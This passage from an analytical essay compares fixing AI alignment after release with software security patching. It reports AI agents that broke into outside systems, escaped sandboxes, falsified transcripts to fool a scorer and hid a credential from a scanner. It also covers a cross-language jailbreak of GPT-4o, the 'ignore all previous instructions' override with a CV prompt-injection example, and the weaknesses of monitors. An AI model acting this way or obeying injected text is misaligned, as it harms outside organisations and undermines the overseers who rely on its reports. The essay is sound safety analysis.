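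There are signs of improvement in the models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. But Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by this trend and knew of no good substitute for monitoring a model's written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra also mentions more often that someone may be testing it, which makes good test results less reassuring.

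### Four break-ins by Claude

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported three similar incidents that it had found by searching its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes how Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations during security exercises built by another company. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

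The first search covered about 141,000 records and missed some that it should have included. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among the missed records. Anthropic had broken into someone's systems in January and had not known about it for about seven months. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the systems they were attacking were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment. Researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded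 that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

The correction matters because the two explanations require different fixes. If the only fault was that the test was connected to the internet, disconnecting it would be enough. If the model was also reckless, it might do something similar wherever it has real access.

Anthropic set stricter requirements for outside testers, hardened its own test environments, added monitors that can block an action as it happens, and wrote new tests based on the incidents. In a simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks newer training may be responsible for the drop, but it found no single root cause. The 30% figure is also hard to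 interpret because the newer models acted only after saying, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

One of the new safeguards, a monitor that reads records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The monitors that block actions in real time caught such behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests.

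Meta and Google confirmed in 2026 that their models, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, had entered real companies' systems during tests.

### Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests and was more inclined than earlier models to deceive people and exceed its instructions.

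This was the opposite of the decision about GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test for the problem and overruled the people who sensed it. In September 2026, it had tests and acted on them, which caused a delay. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. This is some evidence that fixing problems late can teach a company to check for them earlier, as OpenAI's case for iterative deployment predicts.

A model can do harm while its maker is still testing it, so holding back a release does not remove every danger. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for public release. The decision to hold back also depended on one company's willingness to lose time. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

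### The cases compared

The table includes the long-running OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox to post on GitHub.

| Case | How it came to light | How long that took | What the company changed | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | User feedback and staff checks | About 3 days | Instructions, then a full rollback | The update did not; complaints about GPT-4o continued |
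| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Users | Hours | Instructions and review rules | A different failure followed in July |
| Grok on Hitler, July 2025 | Users | Under a day | Instructions | Related faults in Grok 4 within a week |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Users and journalists | Days | Restrictions on the image tool | Reporters still got such images in February |
| "Ignore all previous instructions" | Users | Public almost from the start, but open for 22 months | Training to rank instructions | Variants still work |
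| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Staff using it | Not published | Training, tests and monitoring | Nothing serious in the first several weeks |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Security alerts | Nearly 10 weeks from first message to full response | Isolation, monitoring and training | Another model escaped in September |
| Claude break-ins, 2026 | Searches of old records | Up to 7 months | Isolation, monitoring, tests and training | Less often in simulations, but still about 30% |
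| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Tests before release | Before any public use | OpenAI did not release it | Not applicable |

A late fix works only if someone notices the flaw, and flaws were noticed most readily in the public products. GPT-4o's flattery came to light within days of the model's public release, while OpenAI's own staff saw the first signs of the agents' message board but did not understand them for weeks. Hannah Sheahan of OpenAI writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use. She proposes having models look for these failures in users' responses.

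This is a good argument for releasing gradually. But users report what annoys or shocks them, so a fault they like could last much longer. The people who tried the flattering update before its release, for example, liked it.

Full repair was the hardest condition to meet. Only the GPT-4o rollback clearly removed what had gone wrong, which was possible because OpenAI still had the previous version. A rollback cannot remove a tendency that every earlier version shares. In the other cases, the company usually made the behaviour rarer or blocked one form of it, much as the laboratory repairs left some misalignment behind. The blog thezvi, writing about OpenAI's long-running model, argues that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching the latest symptom, but may succeed if it uses each incident to find the underlying problem.

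All the models in the table ran on computers their makers or partners controlled, and repairs reached customers within hours or days. Even so, the repairs did not reach every use inside OpenAI. On 20 July the company published its account of the long-running model, which by then had a monitor that could stop it. The same day, its investigators connected the attack on Hugging Face to a different set of agents, which had been running without such a monitor. None of these cases involves an open-weight model, so they can't show how well repairs work once people have their own copies.

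The fourth condition is that the flaw does no irreversible harm before it is fixed. Nobody can withdraw all the sexualised images people made with Grok. OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and one Claude model copied user data in bulk and deleted records from a company it had mistaken for its target. Fifteen outside systems installed malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published. Most of this damage was small compared with that of the worms of 2001 to 2004, but the companies had limited control over its extent because, in the worst cases, they learned of the harm only after it had happened.

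The GPT-4o rollback and the repair of the long-running model come closest to meeting all four conditions. In both cases people were watching closely, and OpenAI could quickly withdraw the model or cut off access to it.

### Lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents have sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits against the company. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too soon, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering, and that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and delusions. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

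State officials are also looking into the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August 2026 and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. The warnings in May and June could matter a great deal if any state sues. OpenAI has written that, with the benefit of hindsight, some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

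Allegations in a lawsuit are not evidence that a repair failed. But damages would make a maker bear more of the harm *H* in the break-even formula, giving it more reason to prevent flaws.

### What the record leaves out

The record contains only problems that somebody noticed and made public. The table omits faults that no user complained about and no monitor detected, which makes fixing problems after release look more effective than it is. But a company that corrects a small fault on the day it appears has little reason to write about it, so the record probably also omits many successful repairs, which makes later fixes look less effective.

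Most of the accounts come from the companies themselves, which know the most about what happened but also have lawsuits to defend and products to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the table partly because they published long reports, and a company that published nothing would look better. Anthropic's change of mind between July and September shows that a company can also misdiagnose its own model in good faith.

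Independent checks have been limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and their work did not cover the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigations that also examine whether a developer's planned fixes reliably address the root causes.

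Even the original records can be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, apparently to deceive an automatic scorer rather than people. The changes were small, but an investigator who relies on such records has the same problem Honeywell had after Schell's team edited the Multics log.

The state investigations may reveal more. Outside scrutiny has already added one case to the record, because Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

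## Differences that make AI alignment harder or easier to fix late

AI companies have repeated some of the software industry's mistakes, such as blocking one method of attack without fixing the underlying flaw. But AI systems are so different from ordinary software that fixing them after release could work better or worse than it has for software. A group of AI researchers and a security tester have each compared the two in detail, and both conclude that it will work worse for AI.

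### The comparisons with computer security

In one of six parallels between AI safety and security, Williams-King and colleagues describe safety fine-tuning as a retrofit and compare it with attempts to secure the internet's routing system. Networks use that system to announce which addresses they can reach, but its designers included no way to check that the announcements were true. A network can therefore announce a short route to addresses it doesn't own and receive traffic meant for others. Redesigning the system would now be very expensive, so engineers added secure connections on top of it. Safety fine-tuning is also added late, to a pretrained model that can respond to almost any text, and its examples cover only a small part of that range.

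They tested this by asking GPT-4o what tools they would need to break into a car. It refused in both English and Japanese. When they asked in Japanese for an answer in English, it suggested a hammer, a crowbar and a screwdriver. The Japanese version actually asked how to damage a car, but the model had refused the same question when answering in Japanese. They had not seen the training data, but they guess that it contained refusals in each language and none in which the question was in one language and the answer in the other.

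Williams-King and colleagues concede that a retrofit can succeed, as secure connections built on top of internet routing have. These connections work because they don't depend on trustworthy routing. A network that diverts encrypted traffic still can't read it. Fine-tuning lacks this independence because it adjusts the same weights that produce the behaviour it is meant to restrain. A filter separate from the model is closer to the retrofit that worked for the internet.

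The other comparison comes from *Security Mindset* (2022), a forum post by a tester who writes as elspood and had worked in computer security since 2000. One client's website let a visitor's text run as code in other people's browsers. Elspood reported the same flaw every year because the client kept blocking the text used in the latest test instead of correcting how the site displayed visitors' text.

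Even so, elspood recommends collecting examples of failure, because the software industry needed many before it understood how to fix this flaw properly. AI developers may not get many examples of the worst failures, since the first could be fatal. After a decade of failing to solve software security, elspood spent many years looking for ways to make whole classes of vulnerability impossible, but found them for only about 80% of web vulnerabilities. Elspood expects alignment to be far harder.

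Elspood's post argues that real assurance requires formal proofs, and that these are "provably impossible". One reader replied that although no program can correctly decide whether every other program is secure, a checker can approve some programs, reject others, and send the rest back for their authors to rewrite in a form it can judge. Elspood largely agreed, provided that someone can define the property to be checked. For alignment, the lack of such a definition is therefore a bigger obstacle than the impossibility result. Another reader pointed out that a few experts had known how to fix the website flaw from the start. Elspood answered that the knowledge still took years to spread.

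A more basic objection is that security engineers have opponents, while people who train AI models mostly do not. A defence that stops 99% of attacks may soon stop very few, because attackers switch to the methods that still work. A training method that produces good behaviour in 99% of situations does not become less effective in this way, because nothing in the training process searches for the other 1%.

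This is true of faults like GPT-4o's flattery, which no attacker caused, but not of *jailbreaks*, prompts that people write to get around a model's safety training. It would also stop being true if a model began to work against its overseers. OpenAI's agents came close to that in July 2026, when they found new routes to the internet within days of losing the old one. No one has identified a hostile plan on the agents' part, but the staff trying to contain them had much the same task as defenders facing an attacker.

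### Noticing a flaw that may hide

A misaligned model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, whereas a mistake in code does not change when a tester looks at it. Even without any concealment, the OpenBSD flaw survived for 27 years.

Some malicious software behaves harmlessly when it is being tested. Analysts run suspicious programs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer where they can do no damage. According to Williams-King and colleagues, many malicious programs look for signs of simulation, such as an unusually small hard drive, and do nothing harmful if they find them. Much Russian ransomware also stays inactive on computers with a Russian keyboard. An AI model could look for similar clues that it is being tested, including whether it can reach the internet. The software record on finding hidden behavior is discouraging, because Honeywell could not find the trap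 door in Multics even after learning how it worked.

Models have already hidden particular actions to finish a task or get a better score. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a login credential to get it past a scanner, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their transcripts. Behaving well for months in order to pursue another aim later is a different kind of deception, and researchers have so far had to plant it in models deliberately. However, successful concealment would not appear in the record, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that models don't develop this behavior on their own.

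Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is less worried about some forms of concealment. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects alignment to fail. Christiano argues that developers constantly reward models for doing impressive things, so training would weed out a model that held back its abilities. He also thinks researchers can study deceptive models that are not yet powerful enough to be dangerous. The first argument applies more to hidden abilities than to hidden aims, because a model could do impressive work while hiding its aims.

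The maker of a hosted model can record everything the model does, which is the best defense against concealment. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 typical conversations has about a 1% chance of showing the fault even once, but the records of 100 million real conversations will contain it about 100 times. The misbehavior would appear in these records even if the model behaved well whenever it was tested. Few software makers have a comparable record of what their programs do on customers' machines.

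The traces are hard to recognise. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. If there are 100 bad conversations among about 100 million harmless ones, it will raise 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Someone also has to look for the traces, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover its first break-in. Still, the company was eventually able to search 481 million records.

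A maker can also restart a model from the middle of an incident and change one piece of evidence at a time, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. These methods are an advantage over software for ordinary misbehaviour, but we don't yet know how well they would work against a model trying to leave no trace.

### Repairing behaviour that has no location

A programmer who understands a flaw in code can usually point to the faulty lines and say what they should do instead. OpenBSD's developers, for example, needed to check where a range of numbers began. A learned behaviour may depend on billions of weights and on more text than anyone could read. FineWeb, a public collection of pretraining text from the web, contains about 11 trillion words, which would take one person some 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. When a model behaves badly, its developers can rarely trace the cause to particular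 documents. After retraining it, they know only that the behaviour did not appear in response to the prompts they tried.

But the same lack of boundaries can also make a model easier to repair. Fixing one memory error leaves the others in place, whereas a short round of training can change a model's behavior on questions that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o recovered from broad misalignment after 35 steps of training on secure code. The traces that Dubiński and colleagues later found show that such a repair can be broad but incomplete.

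AI companies also replace their models quickly. At least 61% of the lines in OpenBSD stayed the same for seven and a half years, while OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about 15 months. A company can change the pretraining data when it trains a new model, but not when it patches an old one. But a new model can still have faults that come from methods it shares with the old one. "Ignore all previous instructions," for example, kept working for 22 months, through several of OpenAI's models.

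AI may also help fix alignment problems. Christiano expects AI systems to considerably speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, partly because checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it. The patching studies support the expected speed but not the ease of checking. Models can now write patches in minutes, but many pass every automatic check and fail when a person reviews them. Checking a change in a model's aims should be harder still, because there is no crash to test for.

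### Prompt injection as a test case

Prompt injection looks like the same flaw as SQL injection, but only SQL injection has a cure. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. In an example from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate.

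In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database treats commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token from its input. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give it less authority, but the model has no inherent distinction between instructions and data for them to enforce. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

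A persistent attacker needs only one success. Suppose training makes a model resist 99 of every 100 injected messages. If an attacker sends 300 different messages and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 95%. Filtering out known phrases helps little because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with more authority than the people who may trick it, and limiting what it can do when tricked. While an email assistant reads a stranger's message, for example, it should have only the permissions the stranger would have. It could summarise the message but not send the user's files anywhere. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so it holds even when the model is fooled. He also recommends logging the model's actions, because attackers usually need several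 attempts and the failed ones may reveal them. He thinks a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

This is good evidence that a fault in a model can be harder to repair than a similar-looking fault in software. It is less informative about alignment, because most alignment failures don't involve an outside attacker, as prompt injection does. SQL injection was also slow to fix, even though a cure existed. People described it in the 1990s, but by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of break-ins before better default settings made the flaw rare. He fears that companies are now adding AI to most of their applications just as carelessly.

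### Reaching every copy

Hosted models are clearly easier to fix after release than most software. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update from 500 million weekly users in about a day. By contrast, SQL Server owners had six months to install a patch before the Slammer worm arrived, and many were still unprotected. The evidence for this difference is strong and comes from repairs to products in everyday use.

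Central control spreads mistakes as fast as fixes. The flattering update reached all those users by the same route as its repair. A company can reduce this risk by releasing a change to a few users first, but it has to notice the problem while the group is still small. The advantage of central control also depends on the model's files staying on its maker's computers. If someone steals them, the maker is in the same position as if it had published them.

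Open-weight models are harder to fix after release than unpatched software. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, so even people who delay have a reason to install it eventually. A safety fix to an AI model often protects other people from its user. Someone who wants help with an attack has a reason to keep the old version, and can also fine-tune away the safeguards in a new one. A single copy of a dangerous model may also be enough to cause harm, whereas old copies of a program stop mattering once few people run them.

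A fault in an open-weight model is more likely to be fixed after release when it harms the people running the model. A business whose model deletes its files or deceives its staff will want the repair, and the maker can encourage it to switch by offering a better version. Outside researchers can also examine the weights and publish what they find, as they did with Llama, Qwen and Gemma. But the maker receives no records from private copies, so it may never learn of a fault that appears only there. No maker is known to have successfully recalled an open-weight model, and it is hard to see how one could.

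### Harm that no repair can undo

Barth and colleagues' theorem supports a purely reactive defence only where every attack is survivable, the defender can see past attacks, and the defences are easy to change. Everyday failures of hosted models meet these conditions fairly well. A company sees many attempted jailbreaks, can rewrite the model's instructions in minutes, and survives the attacks it misses. It may also see enough attacks for the theorem's worst-case guarantees to apply.

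Serious failures of autonomous agents meet the conditions less well. Only a handful are known, which leaves little to learn from, and in some of them the companies were slow to see what had happened. The theorem also assumes a fixed map of possible attacks, but a more capable model can take steps that its predecessor could not. Lessons from one model may therefore be of little use for the next, as OpenAI partly concedes. A model capable of killing millions of people or permanently escaping human control fails the first condition, so the theorem does not support waiting.

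Williams-King and colleagues argue that systems whose failure would be catastrophic need mathematical guarantees. They cite a 400,000-line NASA program as an example of what higher standards can achieve. NASA spent about $30 million a year on it, or $75 a line, and reduced errors to 0.01 per thousand lines, or about four in the whole program. At the rates the paper gives for ordinary professional code, a program that size would have 6,000 to 20,000 errors. NASA could state what its program was supposed to do, but Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that a similar guarantee for AI would involve human intentions, which are difficult to express formally.

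### Wentworth's argument

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe should assume that fixing problems later will not work. In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. If that works for alignment, he says, humanity will probably survive. He therefore thinks people should prepare for the futures in which it doesn't work, since those include most of the dangerous ones.

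Wentworth gives several ways that fixing problems after release could fail. The most familiar are a sudden jump in ability, which would leave no time for a second attempt, and a model that deceives its overseers. He puts more weight on ordinary failures to notice a problem. If a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, they will fix some errors but also stop the program from reporting others, which doesn't help customers. Wentworth thinks developers do the same thing when they reward a model for answers that people rate highly, because the model learns to avoid the faults that raters see and keep the ones they overlook.

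People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator and publishes the working design without ever asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Other harms take decades to appear. No short laboratory test would have exposed the harm from leaded petrol, for example. One reader objected that the makers of leaded petrol knew it was harmful and sold it for profit. If so, it is a better example of makers ignoring harm to others than of a problem nobody could see.

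Wentworth doubts that people could judge the answers AI advisers give, even though the advisers might help them find the right questions. He imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the stranger's ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little to tell which is right, and testing the powder is dangerous. The example challenges Christiano's view that checking is much easier than inventing. Christiano's view has more support from ordinary research, but it is least certain where the adviser knows far more than the person checking.

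Other readers objected to the division into futures where trial and error works and futures where it fails. They argued that rewarding well-rated answers repairs some faults and hides others, so more work on such methods might make the difference between failure and success. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the visible faults anyway, because customers complain about them, and that extra research rarely changes the result. His argument may be good advice about where to spend research money, but it doesn't establish how likely later fixes are to fail.

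One reader also thought he should have stressed irreversible catastrophe rather than sudden progress. Even if progress is slow, there is time for only a limited number of attempts before the deadline, and the problem changes as the models improve.

Christiano accepts that the first attempt to align an AI system able to overpower humanity has to succeed. But he thinks researchers can learn useful things before then by experimenting on weaker models and on small-scale versions of the problem. He worries that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so their failures won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. The history of software security gives his worry some support, because customers bought insecure products for decades while better methods were available.

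The flattering GPT-4o update partly fits Wentworth's account. A reward based on users' approval made the model worse in a way that its first testers liked, but other users noticed within days, so the fault was not well hidden. His examples show that trial and error can fail, and the update shows that the mechanism he describes is real, but neither shows how often hidden faults will be catastrophic.

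### Designing systems that are easy to correct

Developers can't foresee every fault, but they can prepare to repair the ones they miss, though they have to do so before release. This answers Grossman's complaint that nobody can design against unknown attacks. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because it had kept it. Microsoft, by contrast, left an old key in use because it hadn't finished moving to automatic key replacement.

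*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes keeping the safety rules in a separate part of the system. The model suggests an action, and a second component, the "Safety Oracle", estimates how safe the action is and how uncertain that estimate is. The system also records how thoroughly people have checked similar cases. An enforcement program then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person.

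In Malomgré and Simoens's main example, a hospital's AI assistant drafts advice for a patient who may be having a side effect from a medicine. If the hospital has checked too few similar cases, the message goes to a clinician first. When someone finds a new fault, the maintainers can often correct it without retraining the model, by making a small update to the safety component that they can test and withdraw if it causes trouble. Malomgré and Simoens call this "patch locality", and it would give faults in learned systems something like the location that a flaw in code has.

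The design resembles Schell's security kernel, which also made every request pass through one small part of the system. But the kernel enforced exact rules, while the Oracle may be another trained model with blind spots. The Oracle also leaves the first model's tendencies unchanged, so it gives no protection when someone runs that model without it. Malomgré and Simoens have built a working version and tried it in two scenarios, one of them a stand-in for clinical use. They say they cannot yet show evidence for all the uses they describe.

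A more ambitious aim is to make the model itself *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people change it or switch it off. One idea, which Williams-King and colleagues take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to build a system that remains uncertain about what people want. It would then have a reason to ask before acting and to keep its off switch working, because being switched off would be evidence that it had misunderstood them.

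In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms considers whether a cautious team could start with a partly corrigible model and improve it step by step. The team would train the model to shut down when told to and to report copies of itself that suggest scheming. They would also read its reasoning, examine its internal activity and test it when it thinks nobody is watching. Harms expects the model to learn an imperfect idea of corrigibility but still help look for its own faults.

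Harms roughly estimates a 25% chance that a jump in ability ruins the project, with 50% for deception and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility means. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The result is very sensitive to the inputs, since halving each risk would raise it to about 43%. Harms presents the figures as thinking aloud, and he calls an attempt to build a corrigible superintelligence reckless.

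Wentworth replies that training can reward a model for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for faults, but cannot directly reward it for actually searching. Pretending may be easier than searching, and people who rely on indirect measurements often measure something other than what they intended. Harms accepts that behaviour can mislead but thinks many varied tests still provide some evidence, much as a teacher can learn something about whether a student understands algebra by setting unfamiliar problems. Christiano adds that one research institute's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is only weak evidence that nobody can find one, because few people have tried.

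For now, companies can correct their hosted models without settling this dispute. They control the computers, so they can retrain or stop a model whether or not it is corrigible. That control weakens as they give agents access to more outside systems, and they lose it when they publish a model's weights.
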